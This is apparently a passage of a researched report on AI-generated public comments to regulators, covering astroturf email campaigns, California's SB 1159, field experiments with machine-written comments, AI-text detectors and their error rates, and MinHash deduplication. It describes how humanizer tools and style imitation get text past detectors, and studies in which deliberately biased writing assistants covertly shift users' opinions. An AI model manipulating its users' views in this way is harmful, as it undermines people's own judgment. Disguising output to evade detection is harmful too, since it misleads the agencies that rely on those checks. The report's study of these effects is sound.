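Sierra Club (2026) names the organiser as the Common Sense Coalition, which is backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66. The coalition used Speak4, a platform that advertises custom letters written with AI. At least 85 emails came through the platform.

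The San Francisco Chronicle contacted people named on the emails, and ten said they had not written them. One called the message "forged", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). If 85 was the full number, the ten denials are 12 percent of it, even if everyone else had agreed. The Bay Area evidence is firmer in this respect than the South Coast evidence, where the known denials are a handful out of 20,000.

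The coalition says its campaign did not use AI. Nichols had written in her commentary that it did, and Tribune News Service, which distributed the piece to newspapers, issued a correction.

Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found lobbying disclosures showing that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council was campaigning on the rules during those months, but the disputed emails date from 2025. The disclosures do not show that Chevron paid for the emails, and the Council did not answer Green's questions about the purpose of the payment.

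In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the water-heater rule by a year, and the Council claimed victory. The new date would be January 2028, with a final vote expected in November 2026, according to iEnergeia's Greek news report *Σκάνδαλο με επιστολές AI για τους θερμοσίφωνες αερίου* (2026). The 85 emails may have helped, but the Council was also openly pressing the district for more economic studies, and no evidence separates the emails' effect from that of ordinary lobbying.

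### Calls for an inquiry and a new California law

Environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast emails. State and local lawmakers then wrote to Bonta about both California campaigns. According to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), they wanted to know who had funded the campaigns, whose identities the campaigns had used without consent, and whether anyone had broken the law. Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March 2026. New York's attorney general had needed internal company documents to answer similar questions about net neutrality comments, and neither reporters nor the air districts have obtained comparable documents from CiviClick or Speak4.

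The legislature acted more quickly. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 on February 18, 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times investigation. The bill passed 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and became law on September 30.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids knowingly using AI to make it appear that a real person contacted a government agency. It also specifies that AI systems do not count as "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's main laws on rulemaking, public records and open meetings. In Cabaldon's example, an AI system has no right to speak for three minutes at a school board meeting.

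People may still use AI for their own comments, provided that the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, such tools may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. The exception therefore covers someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter, but it is less clear how many letters a person may send before it stops applying.

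The ban on false representation applies only if the offender uses AI. If CiviClick and the Common Sense Coalition are right that AI wrote none of their emails, the ban might not have covered the two campaigns that prompted it, even if the senders had used every name without permission. A prosecutor could argue that using AI to choose targets or write a web page is enough, but the text does not settle that point. Lardner had already argued in his letter to the Los Angeles Times that putting real people's names on fake emails should be illegal with or without AI. CiviClick supports the law and says its platform already complies.

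### Planning objections in Britain and invented scandals in Australia

AI tools also help people comment under their own names. In Britain, a service called Objector.ai finds possible grounds for objecting to a local planning application and writes the formal objection. The Los Angeles Times cites Guardian reporting in which experts expressed concern about the service. California's lawmakers cited the British example in the findings of SB 1159 as evidence that the threat to public agencies was "not theoretical".

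Those findings go a little beyond the evidence. Such platforms exist and experts have warned about them, but that does not show how many objections they have produced or whether they have overwhelmed any council. Descriptions of the technology also differ. Planning Magazine describes a British service that automatically sends a resident's objection to every project under review. Such a system could overwhelm a planning office, whereas a tool that helps a neighbour write one letter about one building would mainly improve the letter. British councils decide applications on planning grounds, not the number of objections, so one letter that identifies a relevant policy may deserve more attention than fifty that do not.

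In 2023 a group of Australian accounting academics made a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into the large consulting firms. It included false examples of misconduct generated by Google's Bard chatbot. One was a claim that KPMG was complicit in a wage-theft scandal at the convenience-store chain 7-Eleven. The academics apologised, and one of them took responsibility for using the chatbot.

The authors were real people who gave their own names and held the views they expressed, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong. The firms could recognise the errors because the accusations were about them. If a submission cited an invented study of wetland birds, no reader would have that first-hand knowledge, and an official would have to look up the reference to discover that the study did not exist.

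### Accusations that opponents are bots

Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner, told Planning Magazine that AI comments make all comments less credible. Such suspicion also lets politicians dismiss genuine opposition. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation received about 23,000 submissions on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill, which set out principles for judging the quality of laws. The ministry classed 88 percent of them as opposed and 0.33 percent as supportive.

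In 2025 David Seymour, the minister responsible for the bill, told the broadcaster RNZ that bots accounted for 99.5 percent of the submissions. That would mean only about 115 of the 23,000 came from people. Seymour later said he had been referring to online campaigns, which he argued produce unrepresentative samples.

That complaint is different and much more reasonable, because an online campaign mostly reaches people who already agree with it, so its results can make the public look more united than it is. But the respondents are still people, like the angling club members who signed their secretary's letter. To show that bots had written to the ministry, Seymour would have needed the kind of evidence that exposed the fake net neutrality comments, such as upload records or denials from the people named. The South Coast district had three such denials and still declined to draw a conclusion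 about the emails as a whole.

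## Experiments on readers and writers of AI-written comments

Officials who suspect that AI wrote the comments they receive, as the South Coast district's staff did, usually have no way to check. Experimenters know which texts are AI-written because they generate them themselves. The two field experiments that sent such text to public officials date from 2019 and 2020 and used GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models from before ChatGPT, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. Newer experiments test readers on text from later models or study people who write with a model's help.

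### A thousand machine-written comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

In autumn 2019, Idaho wanted federal permission to add work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which had to decide, took comments on its own website. Max Weiss submitted more than half of them as an experiment, which he describes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*.

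Weiss started with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. He trained it further on 18,896 comments that people had sent CMS about similar plans in 17 other states, after replacing the names of those states, their main cities and their governors with Idaho's. The model then wrote 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that he judged most coherent and relevant.

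Over four days, a program pasted these comments into CMS's web form, with a random pause after each. The site began refusing the IP address of Weiss's laptop after 897 comments, so the program sent the other 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss's comments made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 in the docket when it closed. On November 4, the first business day after the deadline, he told CMS what he had done, gave it a list of his submissions and formally withdrew them. Short tags at the end of each comment let the agency check his list. He estimated that such an operation would cost less than $100.

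Many of the comments made points that could matter legally. Courts had already blocked similar requirements in three states, and GPT-2 reproduced some of the arguments that had succeeded there, such as those about how many people would lose coverage. Other comments described invented experiences, including a social worker's 35 years of helping poor families. Unlike an argument about lost coverage, this testimony has value only if the social worker exists.

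Weiss then tested whether people could pick out his comments. Of 198 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 108 passed a screening round with deliberately obvious examples. Each judged 20 comments, drawn from a pool of 50 by the model and 50 by other commenters, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They got 49.63 percent right, about the same as chance.

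Readers in Weiss's experiment flagged 31 percent of the machine's comments as machine-written, but also 33 percent of those written by people, so Weiss could not use their flags to tell who had written a comment. Nobody who saw one comment from a supposed "physician and health educator" recognised it as fake. Readers suspected some real comments because of typos, capital letters or, in a few cases, a template's instruction to insert a comment, which the writer had forgotten to delete.

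The test put the readers at a disadvantage in some ways. Weiss had thrown out the worse half of the model's output, and the readers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. They were not Medicaid officials, and they saw the comments one at a time, without the server records that would have shown 897 of them coming from a single address. Weiss withdrew the comments so soon after the deadline that the experiment can't show whether CMS's staff would have noticed anything odd when they read the docket. His selection matters less today because current models rarely produce the incoherent comments he had to discard.

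### Emails to state legislators

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran an experiment on state legislators, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They had undergraduates write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, then trained GPT-3 on those letters and asked it for new ones. A program sent about 7,200 legislators a total of 32,398 emails, four or five each, alternating between human-written and GPT-3 emails.

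Kreps and Kriner compared how often each kind of email got a reply. On gun control and health policy, the rates were nearly the same. On education, GPT-3's emails did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. They did about four percentage points worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Across all six issues, the gap was two points.

A summary by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, rounds the total up to 35,000 emails and gives the gap on the three weaker issues as 2 percent. That figure is probably the average across all six issues, since three had gaps of four points and three had gaps of about zero.

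If the emails were spread evenly across the issues, each issue had about 2,700 of each kind. With samples of that size, a real difference of one or two points could easily have gone undetected, so "virtually identical" means within a couple of points of each other.

The experiment shows that messages written by GPT-3 got only slightly fewer replies than the students' letters, but not that legislators believed a person had written them. Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy legislator would not answer a clearly robotic message. But an office may send a standard reply to everyone who writes, or a staff member may have doubts and answer anyway to avoid offending a voter. The students' letters also came from invented constituents. If an office ignored both kinds because it could not find the senders on the electoral roll, the reply rates would match even if its staff could tell the two kinds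 apart perfectly.

Some recipients became suspicious. One email introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter". Others began as a gun owner's letter but were inconsistent about which side they supported. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look for such errors and for a lack of local detail. Later models make far fewer of these errors, and a campaign can add local detail from a mailing list.

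No published field experiment has measured whether AI-written comments change how an agency summarises a docket or what it puts in a rule. Reply rates would not work as a measure because agencies do not normally reply to each commenter.

### Readers who know the style

Hardly anyone had read much AI text in 2019. Practice makes a large difference, according to Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They hired nine people to judge whether English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words were AI-written. Half came from publications such as the Associated Press and Scientific American, and a language model had written the other half to match their titles and lengths.

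The table gives each reader group's true positive rate (the share of AI texts it correctly flagged) and false positive rate (the share of human texts it wrongly flagged).

| Readers | Texts | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss's 108 screened readers | GPT-2 comments | 31% | 33% |
| Four people who did not use models for writing | GPT-4o articles | 57% | about 52% |
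| Five people who often did | GPT-4o articles | 93% | 3–4% |
| Majority vote of those five | Articles from three models | 99% | 0% |

The four inexperienced readers were about as accurate as chance, but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. They took fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI writing, and expected people to write more grammatically than software does. The experienced readers knew the words and sentence patterns that models overused. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been rewritten to disguise them.

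*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* reports a similar result on grammar. Among participants who received no feedback on their answers, those who believed that AI writes grammatically were better at identifying AI texts. General attitudes to AI made no consistent difference.

Readers' skill at spotting AI-written text can fail when the model changes. One of the five experienced readers caught 87 percent of the GPT-4o articles but only 17 percent of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the o1-pro articles rewritten to sound more human. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The other four coped with the change, but all the models in the test are now old, and readers would need to learn each new model's style.

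Comments are also harder to classify than magazine articles. Many are only a few sentences long, and most people writing to a government department adopt a stiff, polite style that a novice might mistake for a machine's. In Russell and colleagues' test, every article was either wholly human or wholly AI-generated. If a nurse gives a chatbot her notes and corrects its draft, her letter falls between those categories, and five good readers might reasonably disagree about it.

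Cost limits this method too. The readers earned $2 an article, or $15 to $30 an hour, so each article took four to eight minutes. Having five people check each of 20,000 texts at that rate would cost $200,000 and take at least 6,600 hours of work. An agency could do this for a few hundred important comments, but it would need software to check a whole docket.

### Easier writing and the claim of wider access

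A chatbot can help people comment who would otherwise say nothing. Law firms and trade associations can pay someone to read a 300-page proposal and draft a reply, but most people can't. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) call the result an "accessibility gap". They ran two tests of whether language models narrow it.

In the first experiment, conducted as a survey, participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model and a control group without one. Those with the model reported that writing was easier, whatever their level of education, but not that they understood the policy any better. In their summary of the work, Arsenault and Kreps note that education remained the strongest predictor of understanding.

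In the second test, reviewers rated the quality of the comments. They consistently rated those written with the model higher, again at every level of writers' education, and no educational group gained disproportionately. Arsenault and Kreps argue that the improvement may still matter more for less-educated people, because it could make their comments good enough for officials to take seriously.

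This argument depends on there being a threshold, and an invented example shows what follows from one. Suppose that officials take a comment seriously if it scores at least 65 out of 100. Graduates' comments average 60 and other people's average 50, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The share of a group that passes is

share = 1 − Φ((65 − *m*) / 10)

where *m* is the group's average score and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If a chatbot adds 10 points to everyone's score, the shares change as follows:

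| Who uses the chatbot | Graduates who pass | Others who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 31% | 7% |
| Everybody | 69% | 31% |
| Graduates only | 69% | 7% |

When everyone uses it, non-graduates become more than four times as likely to pass as before. Graduates go from being nearly five times as likely to pass as non-graduates to about twice as likely, so the gap narrows in relative terms, but it widens from 24 to 38 percentage points.

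The bottom row shows what can happen if people choose for themselves whether to use the tool. Arsenault and Kreps assigned it to participants, but in real life people who are already confident with paperwork may be the first to use it. If polished letters become common, officials may also stop treating polish as a sign of a serious commenter and raise the threshold. A 10-point rise would cancel the whole gain.

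The finding on comprehension limits the claim further, because raising an issue that the agency must answer usually requires some grasp of the rule or knowledge that the agency lacks. By the participants' own account, the model did not give them that grasp of the rule. People like the nurse, who already have knowledge the agency lacks and mainly need help writing it down, probably stand to gain the most. Someone with no particular knowledge of the subject gets a more fluent version of a view that the agency has already heard.

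Experiments that rate mock comments also differ from a real docket in that the participants had nothing at stake in the proposal, and no official had to decide whether to change anything because of what they wrote. Another problem is that control groups in survey experiments may now use AI when they are supposed to work unaided. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34 percent of participants from a popular online research platform said that they used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. If a third of a control group did so secretly, the measured benefit of the model would be only about two-thirds of the real one.

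Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E-Rulemaking*, tested whether a docket full of duplicates, or an agency that uses AI to filter them, discourages people from commenting. Neither of their two experiments involved AI-written comments. Participants read a shortened version of a real proposal on gun sales and then a set of comments, with or without duplicates. In the second experiment, they also learned whether the agency filtered comments with human staff, AI or both.

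People's responses depended on how involved they already felt in the issue of gun ownership. On a five-point scale of willingness to use Regulations.gov, the most engaged group in the second experiment averaged 4.03, compared with 2.33 for the least engaged. Engaged people also trusted the agency more. The researchers had expected duplicates to discourage engaged people in particular, but found no such effect. The choice between human and AI filtering also made no significant difference.

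These null results are weak evidence that the public doesn't mind. The second experiment divided 250 people among 18 combinations of engagement, duplicates and filtering method, or about 14 per combination. Andreu Perez and colleagues cite a guideline of at least 20, which would have required 360 participants. Only 51 people were in the most engaged group, the one most likely to comment in real life. Participants also only stated an intention, without having to file anything. They might react differently to a docket in which half the comments are machine-written, or to an agency that uses AI to summarise comments instead of removing duplicates.

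### How AI help changes the way a writer comes across

Using a chatbot to make a comment clearer may also change what readers think of its writer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another paragraph from the rating, the list or the participant's own paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had produced.

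Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, usually slightly. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

AI help led readers to rate writers 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. It also made their paragraphs seem 23.4 points more informative, and made the writers seem more hopeful and less angry. With AI help, the odds that readers placed writers in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high, and readers were also much more likely to take them for native English speakers with higher incomes.

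The change was largest for people whose own writing stood out least. AI help made the least confident-sounding writers seem 18.3 points more confident, but the most confident-sounding only 2.6 points more. This fits Arsenault and Kreps's hope that people who struggle with writing have the most to gain. But AI help also removes information about the writer. An official can learn something about who a rule affects from a halting letter by someone who has just lost her benefits, while a fluent letter may leave the impression that a policy professional wrote it.

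Giving the model more input reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Averaged over the 20 traits that readers scored out of 100, the shift was 10.5 points when the model saw only the writer's rating and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. Whether a comment is AI-generated or AI-assisted therefore affects readers even when they can't see which it is.

Most writers said they would not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues therefore warned a new group of 669 writers about such effects before they edited the text and again before they chose between the versions. The warnings had no reliable effect on either decision. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance also did not significantly reduce the exaggeration.

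Some agencies may use software to read comments before any official does, and clues to a commenter's social class could influence the software too. Kim (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, examined language models that process public comments and concluded that fairness checks of these models should pay attention to socioeconomic signals. If a model does favour comments that sound educated, AI help could protect a less-educated commenter from that bias but put anyone who writes without AI at a greater disadvantage.

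### Whether the writer's own opinion moves

In the British study, AI altered how opinions came across to readers. Other researchers have tested whether it also alters the writers' opinions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 Americans write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested text whenever they paused, which they could accept with the tab key. In one group, a hidden instruction made the assistant argue that social media was good for society, and in the other that it was bad.

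Independent judges then labelled each sentence. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media was good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad. Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. The effect was largest among those who hurried, but it was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post.

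A survey afterwards found that participants' opinions had shifted less than their writing, by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with about 0.5. Among those with the favourable assistant, 45 percent said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. An agency sees only the text, so it might take the larger shift for the commenters' considered view.

Even when the assistant argued against participants' own opinions, only 30 percent of them thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Only about 14 percent guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. Both findings make it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

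Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because most people do not have entrenched views on it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later studied more contested subjects in two experiments, published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total, and the team preregistered both, recording its plans before collecting the data.

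In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to that position than people who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so new information alone can't explain the whole effect.

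About 30 percent of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggested words, but their opinions shifted too. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the users who accepted nothing probably started further from the assistant's view than the average participant, which makes their shift more striking.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the team measured the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks beforehand, so it could track how each person's views changed. Participants with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's views did not change. The team warned some participants about the bias before they began and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the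 shift. As in 2023, most people saw nothing wrong with the suggestions. About three-quarters called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The newer experiments repeat the original result with better controls and later models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They are not fully independent of it, because four of the six researchers had also worked on the 2023 study. They also do not show how long the change lasts.

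Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or have the assistant's arguments fresh in mind. Advait Bhat, who worked on both studies, examined the writing process in *Reactive Writers* (2026) through 19 interviews and the records of 1,291 sessions. Bhat found that reading and judging suggestions replaced some of the work of coming up with ideas. The writers still felt in full control because they could always change the text.

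Warnings do work in some other settings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested them on 1,500 people who talked with a persuasive chatbot. A label saying that the chatbot was an AI made no difference, but a notice that it was trying to persuade them reduced its effect by nearly seven points on a 100-point scale. People may find it easier to resist persuasion in a conversation, where they can identify its source, than with autocomplete, which suggests arguments partway through their own sentences.

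Changing people's opinions may not lead them to file comments. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight strategies a chatbot can use to persuade people and found no significant link between how much each changed opinions and how much it changed behaviour, such as signing a petition. The correlation was 0.18, but a comparison of only eight strategies could miss even a fairly strong link. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds and the worst for changing behaviour.

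In the co-writing experiments, the researchers chose the tool, the topic and the side the tool favored. A real commenter can choose a chatbot, tell it what to argue and ignore its suggestions, and any remaining slant comes from the model. The nearest real equivalent to a deliberately biased assistant is an AI message generator on an advocacy group's website. Most people who use one already agree with the group, so it can do little to change their overall position. It could more easily add a claim about costs or safety that they had never considered, which they might then send to the agency as their own.

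## Detecting AI-written text across a whole docket

Paying five practised readers to check 20,000 comments would cost about $200,000. At the prices listed in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), the commercial detector Pangram would score 20,000 texts for about $1,000 if each were nearly 1,000 words long, or about $130 if each were the length of a restaurant review.

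Detectors classify one text at a time. An agency can also use deduplication software to find copies, or a distribution method to estimate the AI-written share of a whole docket without classifying individual comments.

### Finding copies and near-copies

One agency used deduplication software to cut 300,000 comments on a proposed rule to 30,000 distinct ones, according to the White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024). Exact copies are easy to find with a hash function, as Kao did, but near-copies take more work. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) compared every pair of comments within each AI-policy docket they studied and marked pairs more than 90 percent alike. In one pair, an animation artist and a small-business owner had sent the same letter with only the job details changed.

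Checking every pair is practical for a few thousand comments, but 50,000 comments make about 1.25 billion pairs. MinHash is a shortcut that compares overlapping word sequences:

1. The software cuts each comment into every run of three consecutive words. "We oppose this dam" gives "we oppose this" and "oppose this dam".
2. The overlap *J* between two comments is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two combined.
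3. To avoid working out *J* for every pair, the software turns each sequence into a number with a hash function and keeps only the smallest number for each comment. Any of the combined sequences is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the two comments match only if they share that sequence. The chance of a match is therefore *J*.
4. It repeats this with, say, 64 different hash functions, which gives each comment a signature of 64 numbers.
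5. It splits each signature into 16 groups of four numbers and picks out the pairs that agree on at least one whole group.
6. It calculates the exact overlap for those pairs and keeps the ones above a threshold, such as 0.80.

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a paper on cleaning a collection of Somali web pages, uses these settings. A pair whose overlap is *J* then reaches the final check with probability 1 − (1 − *J*⁴)¹⁶. This probability is over 99.9 percent for an overlap of 0.8, 64 percent for 0.5, and about one in 10,000 for 0.05.

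If a member adds a 15-word sentence to the top of the anglers' 200-word letter about the dam, the two versions share 198 of 213 three-word sequences, an overlap of 0.93, so the software groups them. The two sample sentences from the farm-rule template, "I urge the agency to scrap this costly rule, which hurts family farms" and "I call on the agency to withdraw this wasteful rule, which punishes small farmers", share only one sequence out of 22, "the agency to". MinHash would almost certainly miss a synonym template like the one used in 2017, and letters that a language model words afresh each time overlap even less.

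Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, used MinHash to group near-copies among 10.79 million comments from Regulations.gov, which produced 7.94 million groups. Of these, 98.7 percent contained a single comment, while the 424 largest held a fifth of all comments. The largest, from a 2017 review of national monuments, had about 98,000. They warn that comments from the same campaign will appear separate if the campaign varies the sentence order or swaps in synonyms. The 7.8 million comments without a near-copy therefore can't all count as independent letters.

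Clustering by meaning, which Kao used on the net neutrality comments, can find some related comments that MinHash misses. It would probably group the anglers' letters together even after a chatbot had reworded them all, but it would also include letters from strangers who dislike the dam for the same reasons.

Language models may make independent comments easier to mistake for a coordinated campaign. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) studied peer reviews of papers submitted to AI conferences. The review closest in meaning to the average of a paper's reviews tended to have a higher estimated share of AI text than the one furthest away. If the same happens with public comments, people who have never heard of each other could ask a chatbot for objections to a rule, receive much the same list, and submit comments that form a cluster resembling a campaign.

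### How detectors score a text

Many current detectors are neural networks trained on texts by people and by language models to tell the two apart. The network gives each new text a score, and the user treats anything above a chosen threshold as AI-written. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more AI-written text. One such detector, Pangram, also divides a comment into overlapping windows and classifies each separately, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*.

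Other detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words in a text are according to a language model. Text from a language model tends to be more predictable than human writing. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) also lists watermarks, hidden signals that a developer builds into a model's output, for example by making it favour certain words. A docket can receive text from any model, so watermarks would help only if the developers of all the popular models added them.

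Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and a free one, a version of the RoBERTa model trained on GPT-2 text. They used 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news stories, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each generated a matching set.

They also proposed a way to compare detectors whose scores mean different things. The user sets a policy cap, the highest acceptable false positive rate, then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how much AI text each one misses. The ranges in the table run from the model whose text was easiest to the model whose text was hardest to catch. The middle threshold is a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

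| Detector | False positives, middle threshold | AI text missed, middle threshold | AI text missed, 1% cap | AI text missed, 0.5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.3% or less | 0.1–0.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% | 100% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.4–14% | 0.8–23% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

The free detector missed little AI text at the middle threshold only because it flagged nearly everything. GPTZero missed 100 percent of AI text when false positives were capped at 0.5 percent. It wrongly flagged the same 0.7 percent of human texts at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. A detector that is quite good overall can therefore be useless to an agency with a strict limit on false accusations.

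The detectors would probably perform worse on dockets than these results suggest. Half of the human texts were excerpts from novels, averaging 967 words, and none were public comments. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same texts they used to measure the misses. The best threshold varied by genre (for Pangram, it was 1.0 on novels and 0.002 on restaurant reviews), so a single setting would produce different error rates for a law firm's long letter and a two-paragraph complaint.

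Many comments are short. Tran and colleagues excluded 2,024 "form comments" from their collection for being under two pages. The term apparently refers to comments typed into a web form, rather than form letters. Their median length was 113 words. Of the genres Jabarian and Imas tested, Amazon reviews (80 words on average) and restaurant reviews (133 words) were the closest in length. With thresholds tuned to each genre, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5 to 0.8 percent of the human-written reviews, GPTZero 1.0 to 2.4 percent and Originality.ai 1.7 to 2.2 percent.

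Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages under 50 words. Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5 percent in one genre, and GPTZero's reached 3.3 percent. The worst miss rates were 22 percent for Pangram and 44 percent for GPTZero, both on news items, but those figures seem to be based on only about nine passages per model.

### Disguised and mixed text

Some companies sell "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to avoid detection. After Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one called StealthGPT, the detector Pangram still missed no more than 5 percent of them in any genre. Originality.ai missed 2 to 21 percent, and GPTZero missed 26 to 77 percent.

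Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the detectors against a simpler disguise. It showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by a particular author and asked each model to write something new in the same style. All three detectors caught almost everything the models wrote from a basic prompt, but Pangram missed 10 percent of the imitations, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. In scientific writing, the genre closest to a technical comment, they missed 24 to 29 percent. A trade association could disguise its comments in a similar way without meaning to, by giving a chatbot its old comment letters as a guide.

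Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages as AI-written, but their false positive rates may still be above zero. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6 percent of human writing would have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on 495 independent passages. Epoch AI's passages came from only 99 authors, all well known, so the result provides even less assurance about other people's writing.

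Another problem is that detectors can disagree about texts that a person and a language model wrote together. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on essays and scientific texts of this kind, in which the model typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. Pangram's open version flagged 94 percent of them, but Binoculars, a perplexity-based detector, flagged only 34 percent. The nurse's letter, with her facts and a chatbot's sentences, might count as AI-written or human depending on which detector the agency used.

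Even a single detector can classify the same passage differently depending on how much text is submitted. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer says a reader accused him of using AI because Pangram had classed a section of about 300 words as entirely AI-written. DeBoer, who says he wrote every word, then submitted the complete essay of about 5,000 words, and Pangram classed it as entirely human. It also classed the section as human when he split it into smaller pieces. When he added 71 words by ChatGPT to 239 of his own, Pangram classed the combined text as 100 percent AI.

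DeBoer's trials were too informal to show how often such contradictions occur, but they do show that the verdict on a passage can depend on the text around it. An agency would therefore have to decide whether to include attachments, or any agency questions the commenter pasted in, when it tests a comment.

Pooling short comments into a longer text can still give unreliable results. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports a test on ten batches of 40 comments, each drawn at random from the same set of survey responses. Pangram classified nine batches as human-written and scored the tenth 80.5 percent AI.

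### Why rare AI text leads to many wrong flags

How much an agency can trust a flag depends on both the detector and how common AI text is in the docket. If 2 percent of 50,000 comments are AI-written, a detector with a 95 percent true positive rate flags 950 of those 1,000 comments. If its false positive rate is 0.5 percent, it also flags 245 of the 49,000 human-written comments, so 245 of its 1,195 flags are wrong.

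| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 950 | 245 | 80% |
| 2% | 950 | 980 | 49% |

Judging by the results for reviews, both false positive rates are realistic for texts of about 100 words. At the higher rate, an agency that asked everyone on the list about AI would question more people who hadn't used it than people who had. If 20 percent of the comments were AI-written, the same detector would be right about 92 percent of the comments it flagged, even with a 2 percent false positive rate.

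### Correcting the flagged share

An agency may not need to know which comments are AI-written, only how many. It can then correct the flagged share for the detector's errors. Let *f* be the flagged share, *π* the prevalence, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate. The flags consist of AI-written comments the detector caught and human ones it got wrong:

*f* = *πT* + (1 − *π*)*F*

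Solving for *π* gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

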